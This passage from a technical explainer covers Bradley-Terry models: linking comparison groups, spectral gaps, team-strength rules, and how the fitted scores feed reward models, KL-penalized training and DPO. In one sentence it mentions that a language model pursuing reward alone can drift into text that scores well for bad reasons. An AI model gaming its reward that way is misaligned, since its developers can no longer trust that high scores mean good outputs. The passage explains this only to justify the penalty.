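In the sparser design, each item has at most a fixed number of opponents outside its group, as in American college football. The total number of comparisons between two linked groups must still grow in proportion to the size of the groups. If each item in a group of 20 meets one item from the next group, there are 20 comparisons between the groups instead of 400. The error still shrinks to zero as the groups grow, provided that every two groups are linked directly or through one other group. The bridge formula suggests that this happens because larger groups have more comparisons between them, which makes the estimate of the offset more precise. Twenty evenly matched comparisons give the offset a standard error of about 0.45, and a hundred give 0.2.

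Yan and colleagues did not prove that the usual confidence intervals work for the sparser design, and in their simulations the intervals were too narrow. With about 100 equally strong items in five groups, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time on average. Coverage was 86% for the difference between an item in the first group and one in the second, and 68% for the difference between an item in the first group and one in the last. In the denser design, coverage was 95%. The intervals were calculated with a shortcut that uses only the number of comparisons each item took part in. Han and colleagues show that these counts nearly determine the resistance between two items when the graph is well connected. In the sparser design, the few links between groups add resistance that the shortcut leaves out. Calculating from the whole graph gave good variances in further simulations.

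Yan and colleagues also fitted the model to college football results from 2010. They started with 684 games between top-division teams, then removed five teams that prevented finite estimates, along with those teams' games. Apart from three independent teams, each team played at most three games outside its conference. Most conference champions had the highest estimated strength in their own conference, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the model performed well. This checks only the order within conferences, which doesn't depend on the offsets between them.

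### Measuring a bottleneck

Later work replaces particular designs with general measures of how easily a comparison graph can be disconnected. For example, a graph of 100 items in two groups of 50 is easy to disconnect if judges compare every pair within each group once but only one pair across the groups.

The Cheeger constant measures how well comparisons connect the items across the weakest split. For each way of splitting the items into two sets, we divide the number of comparisons between the sets by the number of items in the smaller set. The constant is the smallest of these ratios. In the example it is at most 1/50 = 0.02, and it would be 50 if judges compared every pair once.

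The spectral gap measures how well the comparisons expose the score errors that are hardest to detect. Each item is assigned an error, with the errors summing to zero and their squares summing to 1. The spectral gap is the smallest possible sum, over all comparisons, of the squared difference between the two items' errors. If every item in one group is 0.1 too high and every item in the other is 0.1 too low, the differences within groups are zero and the bridge contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The spectral gap is therefore at most 0.04, compared with 100 when judges compare every pair. Shifting all of one group's scores relative to the other's barely changes the likelihood, so the data do little to rule out such an error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove an upper bound on the total squared error that is inversely proportional to the spectral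 gap.

For two dense groups with one bridge, the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on where they are made. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, bound the largest error in any score. If judges compare every linked pair equally often, the bound guarantees accurate scores only with more than the order of n⁵ log n comparisons, where n is now the number of items. The requirement falls to the order of n² if judges compare each pair within a group once and the bridge pair n times, and the groups are fitted separately, then aligned by shifting one of them by the gap estimated at the bridge.

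With 100 items, that plan takes 2,550 comparisons and gives an evenly matched bridge a standard error of 0.2. Comparing every linked pair a hundred times would take 245,100 comparisons without making the bridge estimate more accurate. The plan needs fewer comparisons because it concentrates them on the bridge, not because it fits the groups separately. With a single bridge, an unpenalised joint fit gives exactly the same scores as separate fits.

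The spectral gap describes the whole graph, so it is a pessimistic guide to two items in the same dense group. The bound of Han and colleagues has one term that depends on the resistance between the two items and another that depends on the spectral gap, and either can be larger. The bound also implies that scores are accurate throughout if every possible pair, within or between groups, has a chance of comparison well above (log n)²/n. For 1,000 items, this threshold is about 5%, ignoring constant factors. It falls towards zero as n grows, whereas the denser design of Yan and colleagues requires comparing a constant share of the between-group pairs.

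Han and colleagues tested their theory by taking the real schedule of 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 men between 1980 and 2024 and simulating the results from known scores. For nine pairs of players, including four pairs who had never met, nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap in scores 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. Indirect links can therefore put players who never met on one scale, at least if the model is true. But the simulation gave each player a single strength for his entire career, and real players improve and decline, so a veteran who links two generations may be much weaker against the second than he was against the first.

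### Ways to link groups

The most direct method is to plan some comparisons across the groups. Closely matched items give the most information per comparison, and using many different items limits the effect of one odd pair. Judges must be able to apply the same criteria as consistently across groups as within them. The choice of pairs also shouldn't depend on the likely result, except through the items' scores.

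Anchor items, which appear in both groups, can link the groups when direct comparisons are impractical. Suppose essay R is in both groups, one panel prefers A to R by 3 to 1, and another prefers C to R by 9 to 1. If R has the same score in both groups, C scores log 9 − log 3 = 1.10 higher than A and should be preferred to it 75% of the time.

This conclusion depends on R having the same value in both groups. If R's score is 1.10 lower in the second group, perhaps because the second panel dislikes its style, then A and C are equal, and the apparent difference between them comes from the change in R. The two panels must also be equally consistent. If R's value is constant but the second panel is twice as consistent, the same difference in value produces a score gap twice as large. C's lead of 2.20 over R then represents the same difference in value as A's lead of 1.10, so A and C are again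 equal. More comparisons would not correct either mistake.

Several anchors allow a partial check. If R and another anchor S are one point apart in the first group and two points apart in the second, either the scale differs or at least one anchor has changed. But if every anchor has moved by the same amount, the comparisons look the same as if the anchors had stayed fixed and the offset had changed. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets and found that their ranking depends on features of the data, such as sparsity. So an algorithm that appears in two collections of datasets is not automatically a reliable anchor.

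Li and colleagues simulated overlapping groups of 50 items in which neighbouring groups shared five. Fitting each group separately and then aligning the groups through their shared items usually gave a smaller maximum error than fitting all the groups jointly with a ridge penalty. This may be partly because the penalty pulls the groups' averages together.

Covariates, which are measured features of the items, can link groups that share no items. Suppose comparisons within both groups show that each spelling mistake lowers an essay's score by 0.2. An essay with two mistakes should then score 0.6 higher than one from the other group with five. This holds only if mistakes have the same effect in both groups and the groups do not differ, on average, in anything else that affects scores. The spelling mistakes no longer link the groups if the analyst also gives every essay its own free score, because,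 as Fang and colleagues observe, that score can absorb the essay's fixed features.

The convention that each group's scores sum to zero is justified when items are assigned to groups at random, because the groups' average scores then differ only by chance. With 50 items in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 1 among the items, that difference has a standard error of 0.2, the same as an estimate from a hundred comparisons between evenly matched items from the two groups. The averages of groups that weren't formed at random, such as football conferences, may also differ for other reasons.

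Exam boards face the linking problem when they want this year's pass mark to represent the same standard as last year's, even though the questions and candidates are different. In comparative judgement, examiners read pairs of scripts, including pairs from different years, and decide which shows the better performance. A Bradley-Terry fit puts all the scripts on one scale, and the analyst then relates scores to marks separately for each year. If a score of 0.3 corresponds to last year's pass mark of 40 and to a mark of 44 this year, then 44 represents the same standard. The method assumes that examiners can allow for the difficulty of the questions. An examiner who is more impressed by a complete answer to an easy question than by a partial answer to a hard one will favour the year with the easier paper. This bias affects only the comparisons between years, and it becomes part of the fitted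 offset between them.

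## Comparing teams and sets instead of single items

The rule for combining members' strengths into a team strength determines how much credit each player gets for a result such as a doubles win, and how much a larger team gains from its size.

### Adding strengths

Huang, Weng and Lin (2006), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates*, add up the members' strengths. If Q is the total for a team, then

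P(S over T) = Q_S / (Q_S + Q_T).

Players of strength 3 and 1 make a team of strength 4, which beats a lone player of strength 2 with probability 2/3.

With the Gumbel noise from the first section, the chance that a member performs no better than x is exp(−pᵢ e^(−x)). Multiplying these chances across a team gives the chance that no member performs better than x, which is exp(−Q e^(−x)), the same form with Q in place of pᵢ. The sum rule therefore describes a contest in which only each team's best performance counts, such as a fishing competition between two families where the biggest fish wins.

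To fit the model, Huang and colleagues update one member *s* at a time:

pₛ ← pₛ × (Σ team wins / team strength) / (Σ games / strength of both teams together).

Both sums run over the pairings in which *s* took part. The formula divides each win among the winners in proportion to their current strengths, so a player who supplies three quarters of a team's strength gets credit for three quarters of the win. When every team has one member, the formula is the same as Zermelo's.

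The algorithm's updates never lower the likelihood, but the log-likelihood may no longer be concave, so the algorithm can settle somewhere other than the maximum. Huang and colleagues rule this out only when every team has one member or every contest involves every individual. Their convergence proof also requires each individual to have won at least one contest alone. When some individuals have not, they add a small fraction of a fictitious win for each individual against everyone else combined.

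The method is meant mainly for classification. A program that reads handwritten digits might combine several classifiers, including one that separates the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digits are the players and the two sets are the teams. The sum rule holds exactly here because the probability of "0 to 4" is the sum of the five digits' probabilities. On seven datasets with 3 to 26 classes, the method made about as many errors as a standard way of combining classifiers. In simulations with many classes of similar probability, contests between large sets were worse at identifying the most likely class than contests between single classes.

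### Adding scores

Huang, Lin and Weng (2008), in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, add the members' scores instead, which is equivalent to multiplying their strengths. This makes the log-likelihood concave again. The fit is a logistic regression like the one for single items, with a 1 in the column of each member of the first team and a −1 in the column of each member of the second.

TrueSkill, the rating system that Microsoft built for online games on Xbox Live, also treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel model each player's performance as normally distributed around that player's skill. The system stores each skill as an average and an uncertainty, and updates both after every game.

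The rules give different predictions even when teams are the same size. Suppose each of two strong players would beat each of two weak players 75% of the time. The strong pair would then beat the weak pair 75% of the time if strengths add and 90% if scores add. TrueSkill predicts 83%, because a second player adds noise as well as skill.

With unequal teams the differences are larger:

| Team value | Three against one, all at strength 1 | Three against one, all at strength 2 |
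|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths | 75% | 75% |
| Mean of strengths | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of scores | 50% | 80% |
| Mean of scores | 50% | 50% |

Doubling every strength adds the same constant to every score. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this doesn't change the predicted win probabilities, so comparisons between individuals can't determine where zero is on the score scale. But if a team's score is the sum of its members' scores, a team of three gains the constant three times and a team of one gains it once, which changes the predictions. Games between teams of different sizes therefore determine where zero is. A player with a score of zero makes no difference to the team, and a player with a negative score makes it worse.

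So a default that looks harmless can have large effects. On Xbox Live, a newcomer's skill starts with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. Ignoring draws, a team of three newcomers has a 99.6% chance of beating a single newcomer. If the starting average were zero, the chance would be 50%.

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on games from the trial version of Halo 2, against a version of Elo that treated a team game as a set of duels. With eight players a side, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 38.2% of the time and Elo 39.5%. With four a side, TrueSkill did slightly worse, at 35.2% against 34.9%, and it was no better than Elo at identifying games likely to end in a draw. They suggest that a team's skill may not be the sum of its players' skills in these games, most of which were capture-the-flag. But when each system predicted the four-a-side games that the other rated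 most even, TrueSkill was wrong 37% of the time and Elo 43%, so the evidence against adding skills is weak.

### What team results reveal about members

Suppose A and B always play together and beat C in 75% of games. If C has strength 1 and strengths add, A and B have a combined strength of 3. Any division of that 3 between them fits the results equally well, whether 1.5 and 1.5 or 2.9 and 0.1. The 2006 algorithm still returns a number for each player. If all three start at equal strength and the algorithm updates A before B, A finishes about 2% stronger than B purely because of that order.

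Huang and colleagues point out in the 2008 paper that when a team's score is the sum of its players' scores, players who are always on the same team act as a single "virtual player". A penalty applied equally to all players gives these teammates equal scores. This is a convention, like setting the average score of each unlinked group to zero, and is not evidence that the teammates are equally good.

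Varying the line-ups can make it possible to estimate each player's strength, even if nobody ever plays alone. Suppose A and B beat C 75% of the time, A and D beat C 80% of the time, and B and D beat C 83% of the time. If C's strength is set to 1, the three teams have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, so A, B and D must have strengths of 1, 2 and 3. These estimates are imprecise because each depends on differences between teams. After a hundred games with each line-up, A's estimated strength of 1 has a standard error of about 0.9. A hundred games between A alone and C would reduce it to 0.2.

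When a team's score is the sum of its members' scores, comparisons between teams can determine every member's score only if no change to those scores leaves the differences between opposing teams' totals all the same. If opposing teams are always the same size, adding a constant to every member's score leaves these differences the same, so the comparisons can't determine the individual scores.

Huang and colleagues' 2008 paper applies these methods to the Bermuda Bowl, a world championship in contract bridge. In the 2005 qualifying round, 22 teams played 231 matches. Each team sent two partnerships to a match, usually chosen from three. The paper ranks all 69 partnerships, treating the victory points each side earned in a match as its number of wins.

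To check a ranking, they looked at matches in which both partnerships on one side ranked above both on the other:

| Method | Matches the ranking decided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points won by the partnership's side | 132 | 35 |
| Sum of strengths | 57 | 9 |
| Sum of scores | 51 | 6 |

The simple share credits a weak partnership with its teammates' results. It ranked one partnership from the second-placed team 25th, while the other two methods ranked it 67th and 65th.

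These are the matches that produced the rankings. When Huang and colleagues fitted the models to 162 matches and predicted the other 69, every method did little better than guessing which side would win. They attribute this to the schedule, in which each pair of teams met only once, so removing a match removed the only direct evidence about how those two teams compared. The two summing rules also produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The results do not show which rule is better, and they cannot show how to account for team size because every side had two partnerships.

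### Groups of scores for two responses

Two methods published in 2026 use comparisons between groups to train language models. Both take averages, so a group gains nothing from having more members, but they average different quantities.

Song, Xie and colleagues (*IRPM*, 2026) train a reward model that critiques a response in writing and then gives it a mark from 0 to 10. Such a model may give the same response different marks on different attempts. Their method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling, starts from two responses to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that they rejected. The model marks each response four times, producing two groups of four marks.

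The Bradley-Terry version calculates the probability of preferring the chosen response by averaging σ(chosen mark − rejected mark) over all sixteen pairings of marks. If the chosen response gets 8, 7, 7 and 6 and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5, this average is 70%. Using only the mean marks, 7 and 6, gives 73%. The first figure is lower because it accounts for the variation within each group.

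Training on this probability collapsed. The reward kept rising as the gap between marks widened, even when the order was already correct, so the marks drifted to extremes. The most accurate version uses a simpler rule. A mark for the chosen response gets a reward of +1 if it exceeds the rejected response's mean mark, and −1 otherwise. A mark for the rejected response gets +1 if it falls below the chosen response's mean, and −1 otherwise. In the example, the chosen response's 6 and the rejected response's 7 each get −1, and the other six marks get +1. Training then increases the likelihood of critiques and marks that got higher rewards than others in their group.

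Song and colleagues trained several models on about 21,000 pairs, all starting from the same 32-billion-parameter language model. The table gives average accuracy on two tests of judging responses:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 71.6% |
| Intergroup comparison | 77.1% |
| Judge that reads both responses together | 77.7% |

The written critique may explain part of the intergroup model's advantage over the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, since removing it from a smaller version of the intergroup model lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%. The intergroup model's advantage over the judge that reads both responses is that it needs fewer evaluations. It needs eight evaluations for eight responses, compared with 32 for a rival method that compares each response with four others.

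Averaging marks within a group assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so that a 9 and a 5 count the same as two 7s. This assumption is fairly mild when all the marks are for one response. The Bradley-Terry version also assumes that a one-point lead always gives a 73% probability of being preferred. The simpler rule doesn't assume this, but it still requires the model to use the same scale for both responses.

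Adding a point to every mark for one prompt would change none of these rewards, provided no mark reached the end of the scale. The comparisons therefore do not keep the level of marks consistent across prompts. Only the written instructions address this, by describing what deserves an 8 or a 3. Song and colleagues also require a one-point lead when people had called the chosen response "much better", which assumes that a point means the same on every prompt.

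### Groups of different items

In *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training*, Long, Afonja and colleagues (2026) work with small language models that write artificial rows for a table, such as census records. They prefer to compare sets of different rows instead of single rows, because a single row can look plausible even if the table as a whole has the wrong proportions.

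In each round, the model generates rows and a classifier tries to tell them from real ones. Rows that leave the classifier unsure get a high reward. The method ranks the rows by reward, splits them into a top half and a bottom half, and draws an equal number from each. It then computes for every row

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the current model's probability of writing row y, π_ref(y) is the probability before this training began, and β sets the scale. If Δ is the average of r in the high-reward group minus the average in the low-reward group, the Bradley-Terry probability that the high-reward group wins is σ(Δ).

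The high-reward group wins by definition, without a judge comparing the groups. As with an undefeated item, the likelihood for a fixed pair of groups keeps rising as Δ grows. In their main version, Long and colleagues minimize σ(−Δ) instead of maximizing the log-likelihood. σ(−Δ) falls as Δ rises, but it is much less sensitive to groups in the wrong order. At Δ = −5, the slope of the log-likelihood has magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.007 for σ(−Δ). The two versions gave similar results in their tests.

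Across five datasets, the similarity of individual columns to the real data rose from 86.9% to 95.5%. Training on one-to-one pairs of high-reward and low-reward rows gave 94.9%, so most of the improvement does not depend on comparing groups. Ranking the rows by reward does matter, because on census data one measure of distance from the real table fell from 0.059 to 0.028, but only to 0.056 when Long and colleagues assigned rows to the two groups at random.

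Groups of 16 or 32 rows worked best on the census data. With one row per group, performance got worse over the rounds, but this may be because each training step then used only two rows and was noisy, rather than because the rows weren't grouped.

The method averages r over each group, so a comparison between two groups of 32 counts no more than a comparison between two rows. If r is 0.1 higher for each row in the high-reward group, the model gives that group a 52.5% chance of winning, whereas adding the values would give 96%. The classifier's rewards only determine which half a row falls into, so a row just above the middle counts as much as the best one.

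Averaging also lets a gain on one row make up for a loss on another. Values of 3 and −1 have the same average as 1 and 1, even though the −1 means the model has become less likely to write one of the two good rows. Long and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure patterns found only in rare subgroups.

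## Turning fitted scores into a reward function

A reward model replaces the table of fitted scores with a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y, so it can score responses that no judge has seen.

Springall took an early step from tables to functions in 1973, by assuming that an item's score is a weighted sum of its measured features, such as the number of spelling mistakes in an essay. In a reward model, a language model supplies the features. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design. The language model reads the prompt and the response, and its last layer produces a list of numbers h for the final token, which is a word or a piece of one. One further layer turns this list into a single number,

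r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b,

where w holds a weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training usually adjusts the weights and the language model underneath at the same time.

### The loss

Suppose a judge has chosen one response to a prompt and rejected another. The loss for this comparison is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of one comparison, so minimizing its average is maximum likelihood estimation, with the scores computed by the network instead of fitted as separate parameters. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

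The constant b cancels in the difference, so no comparison can change it. Unless a penalty shrinks it, b keeps its initial value throughout training. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once because reward models overfit quickly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The network gave a reward to every moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards, just as a team's score in the previous section was the sum of its members' scores. The two clips in a pair had the same length, so adding a constant to every moment's reward changed no comparison. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards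 to average zero. The choice of constant matters if the agent can end an episode early, because adding 1 to every moment's reward encourages it to continue, while subtracting 1 encourages it to stop.

They also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time. This makes the predicted probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap), which never exceeds 95%. A careless click on an obvious pair therefore adds at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss, whereas the ordinary loss is unbounded. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

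Developers of language models often collect rankings instead of single choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt repeat the same responses. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The averaging also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the training.

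Breaking a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't. If three responses have equal rewards, multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs gives each ranking a probability of 1/8, but there are six rankings, so each should have a probability of 1/6. The missing 1/4 of the total probability goes to the two cyclic patterns, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) also covers a loss based on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking, which gives the correct 1/6.

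### One comparison per response

Chatbot leaderboards and reward models apply the same formula to very different data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to learn from features that responses share. If concise answers consistently beat rambling ones in the data, the network will also give a lower reward to a rambling answer it hasn't seen.

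*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the paper, explains what the formula assumes about annotators. The assumptions resemble those about noisy impressions in the first section, except that all the noise comes from differences between people. Every response has a fixed true value for its prompt, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for two responses follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ.

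With only one judgment per pair, we cannot tell whether people differ from one another or each person is inconsistent. The assumption most likely to fail is that the biases have the same spread for every prompt. People probably disagree more about which of two poems is better than about which of two proofs is correct.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, and the predicted rewards approach the true rewards up to an additive constant. They treat the features as fixed and assume that the true reward is a smooth function of them, that few comparisons are nearly certain to go one way, and that training comes close to the best possible fit for a network of suitable size. When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt (see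 the next section).

The proof is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real reward model needs. With n comparisons and d features, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(s + d)), where s is larger when the reward is smoother and lopsided comparisons are rarer. If s is 4, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons with ten features, and about 2^513 times as many with 2,048 features, a realistic number for a small language model. Reward models presumably work because what people value in a response depends on far fewer than 2,048 combinations of features.

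The theorem also shows that reward gaps are least reliable when the preference probability is close to 0% or 100%. An error of one percentage point in that probability shifts the gap by 0.04 at 50%, but by about 1 at 99%. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

### When the right order is enough

Developers often use a reward model for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The choice depends only on the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that the truly better of two responses always gets the higher reward. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward meets this condition.

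Nobody observes the true order, but annotators' choices can stand in for it. If annotators pick the better response more than half the time for every pair, the ordering that agrees with them most often is the true one. Adding up errors gives a rough guarantee. If a model agrees with the annotators on 95% of pairs and the annotators are right on 90%, the model orders at least 85% of pairs correctly, because it can be wrong only on the 5% where it disagrees with them or the 10% where they are wrong.

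This argument allows a simpler training method. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and response. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Suppose three responses to a prompt have strengths of 9, 3 and 1. Against an opponent drawn at random from the other two, they win 82.5%, 50% and 17.5% of the time, which gives classifier rewards of 1.55, 0 and −1.55. Their Bradley-Terry scores are 2.20, 1.10 and 0. The order is the same, but neighbouring responses are 1.55 apart instead of 1.10.

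They compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs, using six base language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with added noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to new prompts, and the model that had supplied the labels scored those picks.

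The classifiers usually found better responses, and their results deteriorated less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the classifiers usually did better even though the assumptions behind Bradley-Terry training were true. However, the test measured only how well each method selected responses, so it would not penalize a classifier for getting the gaps between scores wrong. Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which the next section covers.

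### What a KL penalty does with the gaps

Developers also use rewards to train the language model itself. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, since a model that pursues the reward alone can drift into text that scores well for bad reasons. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the starting model's probability. For each prompt, training maximizes

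(average reward) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the model in training writes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the noise scale β in the first section.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the solution in closed form:

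π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, substitute r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z into the objective. It becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π*.

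For any two responses, the formula gives

log-odds under π* = log-odds under π_ref + (reward gap)/β.

Suppose there are two possible responses, the starting model writes each half the time, and β is 1. With a reward gap of 1, the trained model writes the better response 73% of the time. Judges also prefer it at this rate, because both probabilities are σ(1). With a gap of 2, the model writes the better response 88% of the time. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, it does so over 99.99% of the time.

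The final probabilities still depend on the starting ones. If the starting model writes the better response only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 with β = 1 raises this to 2.7%. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the method only reweights responses the starting model could already produce, so a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

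| Change to the rewards | Best-of-n selection | Optimum under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount that depends only on the prompt | No change | No change |
| Multiply by 2 | No change | Same as halving β |
| Multiply by a positive factor that varies by prompt | No change | Same as a different β for each prompt |
| Apply a nonlinear increasing function | No change | Relative probabilities change |

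Adding an offset to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, where a policy is the model's rule for choosing responses. Even a network too small to represent π* has the same best solution with or without the offset, because the offset adds the same amount to the objective whatever the model writes.

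If the reward model's scale varies by prompt, training changes the model more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the true reward gap between the better and worse response is 1 for each of two prompts, but the reward model doubles the gap for the first and halves it for the second. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model writes the better response 88% of the time for the first prompt and 62% for the second. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.33 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the penalty has allowed about eleven times as much movement on the first prompt, a difference that a developer who set a single β would not have chosen.

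In best-of-n selection, the amount of movement from the starting model depends on n, not on the size of the gaps between rewards. With no ties, the divergence from the starting model is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.2 for the best of 500. A correct order is therefore enough for selection, but training under a KL penalty also requires correct gaps.

### Bending the rewards on purpose

Some developers deliberately change the gaps between fitted scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that beats a reference answer 98% of the time has a reward about 2 points higher than one that beats it 88% of the time. A KL-penalized training objective gives that gain the same weight as the gain from 50% to 88%. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a reward with diminishing returns. The method picks a reference response for each prompt, subtracts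 its reward from those of other responses, and uses log σ of the difference as the new reward.

With β = 1, the optimum is the starting model's distribution, π_ref, multiplied by σ(difference) and rescaled. Sampling from the starting model and keeping each response with the probability that it beats the reference response would give the same distribution.

Subtracting the reference reward first is essential. The offset for a prompt does no harm while the rewards enter the formula directly, but it affects the result once a curved function comes between. Take three equally likely responses whose rewards are 0, 2 and 4 points above the reference response, with β = 1:

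| Reward used in training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference itself | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| log σ of the difference | 21.2% | 37.3% | 41.6% |
| log σ after adding 5 to each difference | 33.2% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| log σ after subtracting 5 from each difference | 2.1% | 14.7% | 83.2% |

The responses rank in the same order in all four rows, so best-of-n selection would pick the same response in each case. In the last two rows, one arbitrary offset almost stops training and the other almost restores the original rewards.

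Unanimous preferences are another reason to transform the rewards. They make the best-fitting gap between the two rewards infinite, as with an undefeated item, so the optimum puts all the probability on the winner however large β is. A real reward model gives a finite gap, but its size depends on when training stopped and on any regularization. Identity preference optimization, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by replacing the reward with a Borda score, the response's average chance of beating an alternative drawn from a fixed model. Calandriello and colleagues give its optimum, which has the same form as before. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some effect. With two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and with β = 1 the trained model writes the preferred response 62% of the time.

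### Preference scale and optimization scale

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities,

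−log σ(βΔ),

where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one.

Most work on DPO treats β as a control on how far the model moves from the reference policy, as in the original objective. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), for example, describes β in that objective this way. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also reflects how noisy the judges are and affects how fast the model learns.

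If judges' log-odds equal the reward gap divided by a noise scale s, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty, then the β in the DPO loss is λ/s. With the same penalty, the right β is therefore smaller when judges are noisier. For example, a preference rate of 73% implies a reward gap of 1 when s is 1 and a gap of 2 when s is 2, so the model should move further from the reference model in the second case. The comparisons alone cannot determine s, and developers conventionally set it to 1.

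Learning speed depends on the slope of the loss with respect to Δ, which is −βσ(−βΔ). Δ is zero at the start of training, so the initial slope has size β/2 and is proportional to β. Kruzhilov trained a language model with 4 billion parameters at a fixed learning rate and found that this proportionality held to within about 2% over a twenty-fold range of β.

On the usual reading, a smaller β should let the model move further. In these runs, the final divergence from the starting model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, as expected. But at still smaller values the model hardly moved at all. Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some small tolerance τ. If β is less than 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the beginning. Above that, training stops at

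Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

which is largest when β is about 4.6τ and then declines. The measured curve has roughly this shape. Since Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, the match is only a partial test of the explanation.

DPO losses are also hard to compare between runs, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. A run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 has a loss of 0.31, and so does a run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, although the second has changed the log-odds ten times as much.

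Kruzhilov's alternative loss has the same optimum but removes the factor β from the slope, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the first step. Developers can partly achieve this by retuning the learning rate whenever they change β. Optimizers that adapt their own step size, such as AdamW, also hide much of β's effect on step size until β is very small. Comparing several values of β at one learning rate therefore mixes β's effect on the optimum with its effect on step size.

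### Training choices that change the gaps

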